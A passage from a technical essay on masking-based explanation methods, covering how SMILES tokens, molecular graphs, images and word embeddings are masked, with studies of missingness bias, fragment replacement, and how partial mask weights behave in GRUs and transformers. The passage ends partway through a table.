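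They used the tool on a model that predicts logP, a measure of how a compound divides between water and octanol, an oily liquid. To score a token, they replaced it with other tokens from the model's vocabulary and averaged the change in the prediction. In the molecule they discuss most closely, the prediction was generally as sensitive to changes in the non-atom tokens as in the carbons. They conclude that the model uses the non-atom tokens to represent the molecule's structure. This is plausible, and a heat map of the atoms alone would hide it. But replacing a parenthesis may produce a string that doesn't describe any molecule, so the scores could partly reflect how the model handles invalid strings.

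Other examples suggest that a string model can learn something about the molecule the string represents. Heberle and colleagues show a ring whose tokens have similar scores even though they are far apart in the string. In a model of how chemicals accumulate in fish, equivalent atoms, such as the bromine atoms of hexabromobenzene, often but not always received similar scores.

Chilingaryan, Tamoyan and colleagues (2022), in *BARTSmiles*, faced a further mismatch because each of their language model's tokens can contain several symbols. They pretrained the model on 1.7 billion molecules, using a learned vocabulary of tokens. They scored the tokens with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the slopes of the prediction as the input moves from a neutral baseline to its actual value. To draw the scores on a molecule, they split each token's score equally among its symbols and left out the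 brackets. If `[O-]` were one token with a score of 1, the oxygen atom would get 0.25, and the brackets' 0.5 would not appear in the drawing.

Using these learned tokens was reasonable because, in a comparison on three datasets, they gave an average score of 0.801, against 0.779 for hand-written rules that separate atoms from bond symbols (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). However, units that help a model predict may be worse for explaining it.

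The scores also sometimes separated a charge from its atom. On a test for mutations in bacteria, they usually highlighted the charged nitrogen atom and the double-bonded oxygen atom of nitro groups, but in some molecules they highlighted only the plus sign and the oxygen. Chilingaryan and colleagues point out that the positive charge helps such molecules react with DNA, which is a chemical reason for the charge to matter. But the charge can be scored without its atom only because SMILES writes it as a separate character.

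On ESOL, the solubility dataset, the first token of a string tended to get a positive score whatever the molecule was. Chilingaryan and colleagues calculated the average score at each position and subtracted it. If the average at position 1 were 0.25, a first token with a score of 0.30 would end up with 0.05. The corrected score measures how far a token's score is from the average at its position. The correction may also remove a real effect if many strings begin with similar atoms. The same molecule can be written as different strings, so an atom's position depends on which string is used.

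### The comparison with letters

Hödl, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability Techniques for Chemical Language Models*, object more generally to scoring SMILES tokens, which they compare to masking random letters of a word and rating each letter's importance. They criticize SHAP, a method that hides many combinations of units and averages how much each unit changes the prediction. Removing a token often leaves a string that doesn't describe a valid molecule. Valid substitutes are hard to define, and many would change the property the model predicts. SHAP also assumes that the units' contributions add up, which makes little sense for a parenthesis that has no meaning without its partner.

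The objection also applies to the SMILES2vec masks, which give every character its own weight. Omitting the non-atom tokens does not solve the problem. Hödl and colleagues did this themselves and acknowledged that it biases the result. One could instead divide the score of a bracket or ring digit among the atoms it concerns, but this would require further assumptions.

In *What can attribution methods show us about chemical language models?*, Hödl, Kachman and colleagues (2024) later tested how such scores behave in practice. They took MegaMolBART, a language model pretrained on about 1.45 billion SMILES strings, and trained it further on measurements of solubility in water. The full dataset contains 11,804 measurements. The table gives the average size of the error, on the same logarithmic scale as for ESOL.

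| Model | Random test set (1,181 molecules) | Low-uncertainty measurements (578) | Unfamiliar molecular frameworks (925) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMolBART, average over tokens | 0.595 | 0.439 | 0.931 |
| MegaMolBART, readout token | 0.622 | 0.504 | 1.001 |
| Fingerprint with linear model | 1.650 | 1.198 | 1.736 |
| SolProp, an ensemble of graph networks | 0.49 | 0.34 | – |

An error of 0.439 corresponds to a factor of about 2.7, so the language model is a reasonable predictor and worth explaining. The fingerprint lists small substructures in the molecule, and its linear weights provide an explanation directly.

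Hödl and colleagues applied SHAP to the version that averages over tokens. It gave positive scores to single oxygen and nitrogen atoms and negative scores to carbon skeletons, much as a chemist would expect. The other version makes its prediction from an added readout token, so they traced attention weights and gradients back from that token. The resulting scores fell on a few tokens and often differed widely between equivalent groups in a symmetrical molecule. This method also gave no score to anything that lowered the predicted solubility. Neither method showed the contribution of whole functional groups. The fingerprint model gave weight to larger groups of atoms, but often to uninformative ones such as carbon rings, and its predictions were much worse.

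The SHAP results suggest that comparing atoms to letters goes too far. An oxygen atom tends to make a molecule more soluble, whereas the letter "c" adds nothing in particular to the meaning of "cat". The comparison works much better for brackets and ring digits. The comparison with letters also explains why a list of atom scores can look sensible and still miss the functional groups, just as letter scores would miss the words.

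### One molecule, many strings

A program that writes a SMILES string visits the atoms of the molecular graph one after another. As *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, the string depends on the order of the atoms. For pyridine, the program can start at any of the six atoms and go round the ring in either direction. This gives 12 routes but only six different strings, because the ring is symmetrical:

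n1ccccc1, c1ncccc1, c1cnccc1, c1ccncc1, c1cccnc1, c1ccccn1

The ring digit could also be 2 instead of 1, and one can write the ring in Kekulé form, with alternating single and double bonds, as C1=CC=NC=C1. This string has 11 characters instead of eight, so the same molecule needs three more mask weights.

Models often treat these strings differently. Hödl and colleagues (2023) note that MegaMolBART's output depends on the choice of string, even though its training included randomised versions. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) reports that such variants also disturb a model's internal representations. In the 2025 assessment, reasoning models generally did worse on randomised strings than on standard ones in tasks such as finding the shortest path between two atoms. *MolecularIQ* (2026) also found lower accuracy for randomised strings, Kekulé strings and even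 strings with different ring numbers. The ring-number result is the strongest evidence of this sensitivity, because renumbering a ring changes neither the molecule nor the order of its atoms.

The explanation for a molecule can change with the string used to write it. Pyridine can be written as c1ccncc1 or n1ccccc1. In Goh and colleagues' study, the three characters with the highest weights in c1ccncc1 were "ccn", a sequence that does not occur in n1ccccc1. If the base model depends on the notation, a faithful mask should change when the notation does. But the mask then explains how the model processes one string, and a chemist would be mistaken to read it as a statement about pyridine.

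One could measure this effect by writing each molecule in several ways, transferring the weights from characters to atoms and comparing them. If the predictions agreed but the weights did not, the mask maker might be at fault, although the model might also reach the same prediction in different ways for different strings. Always using the standard string would avoid the variation, but the weights would still depend on the convention that defines that string. Averaging the weights over many strings would make them less dependent on any one notation, but the result would no longer explain a single prediction. *SAT* (Kang, Pyeon and Jung, 2026) instead derives the tokens from the molecular graph, so that all notations of a molecule give the model the same input.

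### Atoms, bonds, features and fragments

A molecular graph has no ring digits or parentheses to score, but one still has to choose what the mask covers. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes node masks, with one weight per atom, from edge masks, with one weight per bond. A mask can also cover features, such as the element or the charge, or whole fragments.

These masks test different things, as the toy network for pyridine shows. The nitrogen (atom 4) starts at 1 and the carbons start at 0. The prediction is the sum of all the atoms' values after one round of adding neighbours' values.

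| What the mask hides | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| All features of atom 3, a carbon next to the nitrogen | 3 |
| The bond between atoms 3 and 4 | 2 |
| All features of atom 4, the nitrogen | 0 |
| The feature "nitrogen" in every atom | 0 |

A third of the prediction depends on atom 3's bond to the nitrogen, even though the atom seems irrelevant when the mask hides its features. The last two rows agree only because pyridine has one nitrogen atom. In a molecule with two, hiding the feature everywhere would remove both.

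Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, optimise an edge mask and a feature mask together. The edge mask multiplies the table that records which nodes are connected, so a weight near 0 blocks almost all messages along that edge. The feature mask has one entry per feature, shared by all the nodes in the explanation. In a dataset of 4,337 molecules with known effects on bacterial DNA, the edge mask picked out a carbon ring and the groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists already associate with mutations. The feature mask for one such molecule picked out carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen, but it doesn't show *which* oxygen atom matters. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* leaves single-feature explanations out of its comparison because they do not represent the structure of the graph.

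In a graph of nitrobenzene, for example, the nitrogen atom's charge is typically one of its features, so an atom mask hides the element and the charge together. Ying and colleagues' feature mask can hide one without the other, but only for all atoms at once.

A fragment mask could give the whole nitro group one weight, which is closest to how a chemist would describe the molecule. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes SubgraphX, a method that searches for explanations among such connected pieces. However, a single weight cannot show which atom in the group matters most, and someone has to decide where each fragment begins and ends. Removing a fragment also creates a gap, which someone must fill or leave open.

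Even a single molecule can be drawn as different graphs. Chemists can draw an amino acid with neutral NH₂ and COOH groups, or with a hydrogen moved from the COOH to the NH₂ so that both groups are charged. Guidotti and Puglioli (2026), in *Aligning Molecular Graph Explanations with Chemical Identity via InChIfied Invariants*, studied such alternative drawings in a collection of one million graphs. They counted two graphs as equivalent if they had the same International Chemical Identifier, a standard code for molecules. Commonly used features were identical for only 0.35% of equivalent pairs, and explanations based on them varied substantially. With features that follow the identifier's rules, the share rose to 99.62%. They regard such consistency as only a minimum requirement, since an explanation can be consistent and still make no chemical sense.

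### A picture, a string and a graph

A molecule can also be given to a model as a picture. *MaskMol* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) converts SMILES strings into drawings for a vision transformer. Most of each drawing is blank, and the pixels contain no explicit chemical information. Pretraining therefore covers the pixels of an atom, a bond or a larger group and trains the network to identify what is missing. The model's unit is an image patch, but the masks follow the outlines of units that people use, such as atoms.

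On ten datasets with many pairs of similar molecules that differ greatly in potency, the model that used drawings had an average error 11.4% lower than that of the next-best pretrained model, which used graphs. Cheng and colleagues suspect that graph networks blur small differences when they combine information from neighbouring atoms. For solubility, however, SolProp's graph networks made smaller errors than MegaMolBART, which used strings. Predictive accuracy therefore does not show which form is best in general.

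Pyridine looks like this in the three forms:

| | Picture | String | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nitrogen atom | The pixels of a letter N | The character n | A node |
| The carbon atom opposite | A corner between two lines | The first c in c1ccncc1 | A node |
| The bond between atoms 1 and 6 | A line | A pair of digits | An edge |
| What depends on convention | Orientation, size, line width | Starting atom, direction, ring number | How to record charges and double bonds |

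Pixels are a natural place to start for a photograph because the camera records them. A molecule has no such raw form. People designed drawings, strings and graphs to describe it, and a mask shows which parts of one description a model needs. If a mask gives pyridine's nitrogen atom a high weight in a string model, that weight should at least stay high when the string changes from c1ccncc1 to n1ccccc1, another way to write the same molecule, before anyone concludes that the atom matters to the model.

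## What it means to remove an input

A mask weight of 0 is supposed to remove its unit, but most networks cannot run on an input with a unit missing, so something has to replace it. The adding model in the first section gave 7 or 19.5 for the same mask, depending on whether 0 or 5 replaced the hidden units, and real networks allow many more choices of replacement.

| Input | Way of removing a unit | What the network then receives |
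|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Black | A dark patch with sharp borders |
| | Average colour | A grey patch, usually with softer borders |
| | Blur | A smooth patch that keeps its rough colours |
| Text | Zero embedding | A position with no content |
| | Padding token | A symbol that normally fills up short texts |
| | Mask token | A special symbol for a hidden word |
| | Deletion | A shorter text |
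| Molecular graph | Zeroed atom features | A blank atom that keeps its bonds |
| | Deleted atoms | A structure with loose ends |
| | Hydrogen cap | A smaller molecule |
| | Substitute fragment | A different molecule |

Phillips and colleagues remove inputs by multiplying by zero in all three experiments, but the effect depends on how the network processes a zero.

### Black patches and false edges

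The 3 × 3 kernel from the first section, with 1s on the left and −1s on the right, outputs 0 on a uniform patch of 9s. If a mask turns the right-hand column black, the output becomes 3 × 9 − 3 × 0 = 27, which is more than the 24 the kernel gave for a real edge between 9s and 1s. If the mask fills the column with an average grey of 5, the output is 27 − 15 = 12. Blurring a uniform area doesn't change it, so the output stays at 0.

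Multiplying a pixel by 0 makes it grey rather than black if the images are first shifted so that their average colour is 0, as is common. Zero padding puts zeros around every training image, but never inside it.

Blacking out parts of an image can badly mislead a classifier. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16 × 16 patches of photographs and ran ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on the result. It labelled a flatworm a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. With half the patches hidden at random, predictions across the dataset were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A grid of black squares looks like a crossword, so the classifier was responding to the mask. They call this distortion missingness bias.

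The bias appeared even when they hid the least relevant patches first, and by the time a quarter of the image was black, most predictions had little to do with its content. The bias also affected explanations. When they ran LIME with eight different colours for the hidden patches, the highest-scoring patches for one colour overlapped with those for another barely more than random selections would.

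This affects a mask maker too, because it learns only from the base model's prediction on the masked image. If hiding a patch of sky would create an edge that makes the classifier more likely to predict "maze", training favours keeping the sky, even though it provided no evidence of a dog.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without masking:

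bias = Σ q(c) · log( q(c) / p(c) )

where p(c) is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) is the share of masked ones. Suppose a brain-scan model calls half of all complete scans healthy but 90% of masked ones. The bias is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. A score of 0 does not prove that masking is harmless, though. If masking turned half the "tumour" predictions into "healthy" and half the "healthy" ones into "tumour", the shares would stay the same and the bias would be 0.

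### Convolution around a hole

Because a vision transformer labels each image patch with its position, it can simply run on fewer patches. When Jain and colleagues dropped patches in this way, the predictions stayed spread across the classes and usually remained sensible. A convolution needs a complete grid. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a way to approximate the same thing, which they call layer masking. At every convolution or small pooling layer, it

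1. sets the hidden cells to zero and then fills those near the border with the average of their visible neighbours, as far in as the kernel reaches
2. applies the layer as usual
3. counts an output cell as visible if at least one cell in its window was visible, and hides the rest.

At the end, the network averages its features over only the visible cells. In the example with the 9s, the first step fills the hidden column with 9s, so the kernel outputs 0 and the false edge disappears.

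Balasubramanian and Feizi hid a growing share of the patches and averaged ResNet-50's accuracy across those shares. A score of 1 would mean the network was always right.

| | Random order | Most relevant patches first | Least relevant patches first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Average grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

Hiding the most relevant patches should reduce accuracy more than hiding random ones. When the hidden patches were filled with black or grey, it reduced accuracy less, because relevant patches tend to lie together while random ones are scattered in a pattern like a crossword grid. With layer masking, hiding the relevant patches does reduce accuracy more, which is better evidence for the method than its higher accuracy alone. Accuracy was still above 70% with half the patches hidden at random.

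The outline of a mask can also reveal what it hides. A black mask shaped like sunglasses still looks like sunglasses. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi hid the main object in each photograph, then cut the mask into quarters and swapped them diagonally, which kept the hidden area the same size but destroyed its outline. Layer masking had the lowest average accuracy with the intact outline and the highest with the scrambled one, so it depended least on shape. A mask's colour can also lead the network to a wrong answer, as when black masking made it mistake one species of grouse for the black grouse.

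They also report that LIME agrees better with the object's outline under layer masking (0.250, against 0.078 for grey and 0.020 for black, where 1 is perfect). This is evidence only that the explanations are plausible. One limit of layer masking is that its third step shrinks the hidden region at each convolution. The method also requires a hard mask, so it would not work unchanged with the soft image masks of Phillips and colleagues.

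### Blur, inpainting and corrected outputs

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a fixed colour doesn't necessarily remove information, and recommends blur and inpainting, in which a second model fills the gap with something plausible. Balasubramanian and Feizi object to both. A classifier may still work well when a region it depends on is blurred, which makes the region look unimportant. An inpainting model filling the gap where a dog's snout was may well paint another snout.

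Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's output instead of changing the masked input. They replace the list z of class scores for a masked input with Wz + b, choosing W and b so that the corrected prediction matches the one for the complete input as often as possible. On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, this correction was competitive with, and often better than, remedies that need much more computation, including retraining the model. Masking with the average colour instead of black, or deleting words instead of replacing them, gave inconsistent results. Some models accept missing values by design, but on two of the tables this feature may have made the bias worse.

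The correction uses only the class scores, so it can't recover details the network has already lost. Its success suggests that much of the bias is a general shift towards certain classes. However, an explanation made with it describes the base model and the correction together.

### A zero word in a recurrent network

In the film-review model, a weight of 0 turns a word's embedding into a list of zeros. With x = 0, the terms Wᵣx, W_zx and Wx drop out of the GRU equations, which leaves

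- r = σ(Uᵣh)
- z = σ(U_zh)
- h̃ = tanh(U(r · h))
- h_new = z · h + (1 − z) · h̃

The network still takes a step. For example, let the state be a single number, h = 0.8, with Uᵣ = U_z = 1 and U = 0.5. Then

- r = z = σ(0.8) = 0.69
- h̃ = tanh(0.5 × 0.69 × 0.8) = 0.27
- h_new = 0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.27 = 0.64

Hiding one word reduces the state from 0.8 to 0.64, and hiding two more reduces it to 0.36. Deleting all three words instead would leave the state at 0.8.

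The state stays the same only if z is 1, which σ never quite reaches, or if the candidate h̃ equals the old state. The second case occurs at h = 0, so a zero word at the start of a review changes nothing, but a zero word later on changes the state. Most software also adds learned constants to the equations, so even the first zero word can change the state.

Phillips and colleagues' model next averages the states over all the words, so the hidden positions count a second time. In the example, the four states are 0.8, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36, and their average is 0.57. Deleting the hidden words would give 0.8, and counting them as zeros in the average would give 0.2. The actual average falls between these values because the hidden positions carry a fading copy of the visible word before them. An isolated highlighted word may therefore influence the masked prediction more than it influenced the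 original one.

Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, ran into a related problem with a transformer that classifies DNA sequences. They trained a mask maker that multiplies the embeddings by its weights, much like the one for film reviews. They argue that a fully hidden sequence should give every class about the same probability. Their classifier, which averages its outputs over all positions, did not do this, so they had to apply the mask again just before the average.

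Their requirement is easy to test on the film-review model, which should give a review of nothing but zeros about a 50% probability of being positive. Phillips and colleagues report no such check. SMILES2vec can't be tested this way, because it always outputs a solubility and no particular solubility means "no information".

### Padding, mask tokens and deletion

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five ways to remove a word: a zero embedding, the mask token, deletion, an attention mask and an average over possible replacement words. The attention mask works in transformers, where it stops other positions from using the hidden one.

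Unlike the other ways of removing an input, deletion leaves no gap. It can also change the meaning of what remains. For example, deleting "not" from "not good" leaves a fluent phrase with the opposite meaning, so a change in the prediction shows that "not" mattered. But if deleting "not" from "not only dull but long" changes the prediction, the cause might be the odd wording that remains.

A model that pads short texts encounters padding tokens during training, but not in the middle of a text, where masking can put them. SMILES2vec, for example, processes a lot of padding beyond the ends of its strings but none between two atoms. A mask token has a learned meaning only if training included it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict hidden tokens, in which the mask token comes to represent "no information at this position". Models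 trained only to predict the next token have no equivalent token, and both the zero embedding and the padding token are out-of-distribution inputs for them.

Hase and colleagues are unconvinced by a common argument for why it matters if replacing part of an input makes it strange to the model. The argument is that nobody can then tell whether the prediction fell because information was missing or because the input was strange. They reply that, for a given trained model, the replacement caused the change, and that asking what would have happened if the input had been familiar is asking about a different model.

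Suppose someone trains a model to label single words as positive or negative, then explains its predictions by replacing each word with the mask token. Each explanation compares the prediction for a word with the prediction for the mask token. Because the mask token never appeared in training, the second prediction depends largely on the network's random initial values. The explanations therefore partly reflect chance, although people expect them to reflect what the model learned from data. The same argument applies to a zero embedding in the film-review model and to a zeroed character in SMILES2vec. One remedy is to include masked inputs in training, but this produces a different model.

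Researchers still use zeros, though some check how much their results depend on this choice. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), a study of explanation methods for language models, repeated its main comparison with padding tokens instead of zero embeddings. One of the study's own methods was again best or tied for best in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and its ranking against older methods stayed the same for two of the three model families. This is some support for the ranking, but both replacements are unfamiliar inputs and could share the same fault. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over deletion, the attention mask and the mask token. Averaging makes the results less dependent on any one method of removal, but it hides differences among the three.

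*XU-RS* (2026) uses a more informative control. It sets the embedding of the highest-ranked token to zero, measures the effect on a language model's uncertainty, and subtracts the average effect of doing the same to 20 randomly drawn tokens. The subtraction cancels any disturbance that a zero causes wherever it appears. Disturbances that depend on position or word type remain, because the random tokens do not match the top token in either respect.

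### Blank atoms that pass messages

Deletion is riskier in a SMILES string than in a sentence. Removing one C from CCCCCCCCc1ccccc1, octylbenzene, gives heptylbenzene, a real molecule with a shorter chain. Removing the final 1 leaves the ring unclosed, so the string no longer describes a molecule. Graphs avoid this problem, but deletion causes a different one. Removing the nitro group from nitrobenzene might give a graph network the following input:

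| Method | Input to the network |
|---|---|
| Zero the features | Nine atoms and nine bonds, with three blank atoms |
| Delete the atoms | A six-carbon ring in which one carbon has a loose end |
| Cap with hydrogen | Benzene |
| Substitute a methyl group | Toluene |

The second and third rows can differ only in the stored atom features. Graph models often store each atom's number of hydrogens and neighbours. After deletion, the ring carbon that held the nitro group may still have the entries "no hydrogen, three neighbours" although it has only two neighbours left. Updating the entries to "one hydrogen, two neighbours" turns the structure into benzene. Hydrogen caps work well for groups at the edge of a molecule, but if the group is in the middle, capping both ends leaves two separate molecules.

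Zeroing an atom's features removes the least, because the blank atom keeps its bonds and can still receive a message in one round and pass it on in the next. In the toy network for pyridine, a blank atom 3 receives the nitrogen's value in the first round and passes it to atom 2 in the second. If atom 3 and its bonds were removed, atom 2 would still be at 0 after two rounds, because the message would have to travel the long way round the ring.

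### Hiding a fragment after message passing

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Chemistry-intuitive explanation of graph neural networks for molecular property prediction*, avoid blank atoms by removing a fragment at a later stage. Their method, Substructure Mask Explanation, first runs all the rounds of message passing on the intact molecule. It hides the fragment only when the network combines the atoms' states into one list of numbers for the whole molecule:

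molecule = Σ w(v) · h(v) · m(v)

where h(v) is the final state of atom v, w(v) is a learned weight and m(v) is 0 for atoms in the fragment and 1 for the others. The fragment's score is the prediction for the complete molecule minus the prediction with the fragment hidden.

The method is attractive because no message passes through a broken structure and chemists recognise the fragments. Wu and colleagues use 33 functional groups and two established schemes for cutting up molecules. One scheme breaks bonds likely to be useful in synthesis, and the other separates rings and their connecting chains from side chains. For ESOL, they explain the average of ten graph networks, and the scores have the signs a chemist would expect. Hydroxyl groups (OH) raise the predicted solubility and bulky carbon groups lower it.

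The drawback is that the other atoms' states already contain some of the fragment's information by the time it is removed. In the toy network, every value in the final states comes from the nitrogen, and the prediction is the sum of those states.

| | Complete molecule | Nitrogen's features zeroed at the start | Nitrogen hidden after message passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Three rounds | 27 | 0 | 20 |

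Zeroing the nitrogen at the start credits it with the entire prediction. Hiding it at the end credits it with a third after one round and 26% after three, and the rest goes to the carbons. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that hiding an atom's final state also hides part of the information about its neighbours. The score therefore applies to a region without sharp borders, even though the diagram shows a clearly outlined group.

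Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2026) use the same method in *Variational Quantum Attention for Molecular Graph Learning* and state that it leaves the graph and the message passing unchanged. Some of their networks average the atoms' states, and they still count hidden atoms when dividing by the number of atoms. In the toy example after one round, hiding one atom lowers the average from 3/6 = 0.50 to 2/6 = 0.33, whereas dividing by the five remaining atoms would give 0.40. A hidden atom therefore acts as an atom whose final state is zero, which may be another unfamiliar input for the layers that follow.

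Removal can also fail because inputs are redundant, rather than because of the network's mechanics. In a molecule with three groups that each signal toxicity to DNA, Wu and colleagues found that hiding the amino group alone changed the predicted probability by only 0.003, because the other two were enough to support the prediction. They also hide random combinations of fragments, up to 100 from each of the two cutting schemes, to find groups that matter together.

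In one check, they replaced a methyl group in a compound with each of 17 other groups and compared the new predictions with each group's average score. The prediction moved in the expected direction for 15 of the 17. This is good evidence that the scores carry real information about the model, and it comes from actual molecules with nothing missing.

### Replacing a fragment with another fragment

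*Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking*, by Łukasz Janisiów and colleagues, uses such replacements as its masking method. The method removes the atoms in question, records where they were attached, and uses a generator to fill the gap with several alternative fragments. It then takes the average prediction over the new molecules as the prediction for the masked molecule.

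The study uses two generators, CReM and DiffLinker. CReM takes fragments from a database of known compounds and inserts them only where they have occurred next to the same kind of atoms. It always replaces a whole ring, even if only one of the ring's atoms is being removed. DiffLinker places new atoms in three-dimensional space between the remaining pieces. It can complete part of a ring, but sometimes produces molecules that are invalid or impossible to make.

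If a masking method hides a fragment, the prediction can't depend on what the fragment was. To test for leakage of this information, Janisiów and colleagues collected 881 substructures and, for each, an average of 52 larger molecules that contain it. For each substructure, they picked the two molecules with the greatest difference in predicted solubility, masked everything the two did not share, and measured the difference again, which should fall to zero if nothing leaks.

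| | One attachment point | Several attachment points | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 2.81 (517 pairs) | 2.52 (638 pairs) | 2.91 (783 pairs) |
| Zeroed features | 2.08 (517 pairs) | 1.60 (638 pairs) | 1.80 (783 pairs) |
| CReM fragments | 1.68 (454 pairs) | 1.32 (341 pairs) | 1.72 (510 pairs) |

With one attachment point, zeroing the features removes only 26% of the gap between two molecules whose visible parts are identical. The remaining gap of 2.08 on the logarithmic scale is a factor of about 120 in solubility. The blank atoms still show the hidden part's size and how its atoms are connected. In some pairs, zeroing even widens the gap. CReM does better but still removes only 40%. DiffLinker also does better than zeroing and has the best result in the last column.

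Some of the gap that remains with CReM is puzzling. Both molecules in a pair have the same visible part, and in the first column the same attachment point, so an ideal generator would produce the same replacements for both. The gap may come from sampling only a limited number of fragments, or from replacements that depend on the size of what they replace.

CReM also fails on many pairs, especially when a fragment has more than two attachment points, so the rows do not cover the same molecules. In the first column, CReM handled 63 fewer pairs than zeroing. For the two methods to be equally good on the other 454, zeroing would need an average gap of 5.0 on those 63, which seems unlikely. In the second column, CReM failed on 297 pairs, and an average gap of only 1.9 on them would make the methods equal. The figure for the third column is also about 1.9. CReM's advantage over zeroing is therefore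 fairly secure for single attachments and uncertain for the rest.

The second experiment, the consistency test, checks whether hiding atoms moves the prediction in the direction the explanation implies. If an explanation method marks atoms as raising the predicted solubility, hiding them should lower it. Janisiów and colleagues tested this on five properties, with 18 graph networks for each, always hiding the 10% of atoms with the strongest effect in one direction. The table gives the range of average scores over the five properties, where 50% is chance.

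| Explanation method | Zeroed features | CReM | DiffLinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 76–84% | 63–76% | 54–59% |
| Integrated gradients | 70–84% | 52–68% | 53–54% |
| GNNExplainer | 55–62% | 52–60% | 51–52% |
| Saliency | 52–63% | 49–53% | 49–52% |
| Random atoms | 50% | 49–50% | 50% |

Grad-CAM scores atoms by combining the network's late features with the slope of the prediction, while saliency uses the slope alone. Zeroing produces the highest scores, but it isn't necessarily the best method. Janisiów and colleagues suspect that leaked structure inflates the scores. Some explanations may also score well because they perform nearly the same operation as the test. Integrated gradients, for example, usually starts from an input of zeros, so it should predict the effect of zeroing well.

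The choice of replacement can change which explanation method scores higher. For a model that predicts whether molecules block the liver enzyme CYP3A4, integrated gradients scored 84% and Grad-CAM 79% with zeroed features. With CReM fragments, integrated gradients scored 56% and Grad-CAM 72%. The scores also vary a great deal between networks. For solubility with CReM, Grad-CAM's score of 63% has a standard deviation of 21 points.

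DiffLinker's low scores could mean that the explanations are poor, or that its odd molecules make the predictions erratic. The test's results are also harder to interpret because the explanation method being tested helps select the test cases. The test discards a new molecule if the method rates the replacement atoms as an even stronger influence, in the same direction, than the original atoms.

The replacements can also serve as explanations. For a molecule that the model predicted would block hERG, a channel in heart cells, Grad-CAM highlighted a positively charged nitrogen group. When CReM replaced it with neutral groups, the model predicted no blocking. Unlike a heat map of the atoms, this result suggests what a chemist could change. Only 30% of CReM's replacements on this dataset changed the predicted class, compared with 61% of DiffLinker's, but CReM's molecules looked easier to make.

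### Without the part, or with another part

Removing part of an input can test what the model does without that part, or what it does with a different part in the same place. Dropping patches from a vision transformer comes close to the first test. For a convolutional network, a GRU or most graph networks, every practical method except deletion performs the second. This includes setting the part to zero, which replaces it with an unusual value.

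The measured effect of removing an input depends on what replaces it. Suppose a model predicts a solubility of −1.8 for nitrobenzene, −1.6 for benzene, which has hydrogen in place of the nitro group, and −2.5 on average for versions with other common groups there. The nitro group then lowers the prediction by 0.2 compared with hydrogen, but raises it by 0.7 compared with the average for the other groups. Both statements are true of the model, but a map that colours the nitro group red or blue shows only one of them.

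Realistic replacements remove the false edges and blank atoms, but they also change what the score measures. In "a complete waste of time", almost any language model asked to fill in the last word would choose "time" again. The film-review model's prediction would not change, so the word would score about zero even if the model relied on it heavily. With realistic replacements, the score measures how much a unit adds to the information already in its surroundings. This is often what a chemist choosing between fragments wants to know. For checking whether a model has learned to rely on a particular word, it may be better to delete the word or use a replacement that carries no hint of it, even though the resulting input is strange.

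## Partial masks and the information they let through

The third premise behind a masking explanation is that a weight measures how much the base model relies on a unit, so it should rely more on a unit at 0.8 than on one at 0.2. A weight of 0 or 1 is fairly clear once someone has chosen a replacement value, but weights in between are common and harder to interpret. The sigmoid and softplus functions that Phillips and colleagues use for images and molecules never output exactly 0, so those masks never hide a unit completely.

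### A word at a quarter of its strength

A mask weight of 0.25 turns a pixel into a darker one that a camera could have produced, but a word can't be scaled this way. A text model stores each word as its number in a vocabulary list, and a quarter of word 812 would be word 203, a different word. The mask therefore multiplies the word's embedding. If the embedding of "apple" is (4, 3), a weight of 0.25 turns it into (1, 0.75), which reduces its length from 5 to 1.25 and keeps its direction the same. Berman and colleagues, who also use "apple" as their example, argue that the shortened embedding keeps the word's meaning and reduces its influence.

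How much influence the word loses depends on what the network does next. A GRU passes its candidate state through tanh. Suppose the word contributes 5 to the tanh's input and everything else contributes 0.

| Weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number inside the tanh | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Candidate state | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.46 |

Halving the weight changes almost nothing, and reducing it to a tenth still leaves nearly half the effect. Transformers can be even less sensitive to the weight. Most contain layer normalisation, a step that subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides by their spread. It turns both (4, 2, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0) into (1.22, 0, −1.22). If this step comes directly after the mask, and the embedding reaches later layers by no other route, every weight above 0 has practically the same effect as a weight of 1.

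### Dimming everything at once

Some networks make their decision without regard to the overall strength of the input. A ReLU layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W and replaces negative results with 0. If the layer adds no constants, then for any a above 0

relu(W · ax) = relu(a · Wx) = a · relu(Wx)

The next layer receives a times its usual input and passes on a times its usual output, and so on to the end, which gives

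f(ax) = a · f(x)

Pooling layers and convolutions without the constant u scale in the same way. The example below shows how three class scores change when a mask gives every pixel a weight of 0.1.

| Class | Score, full image | Probability | Score, mask of 0.1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
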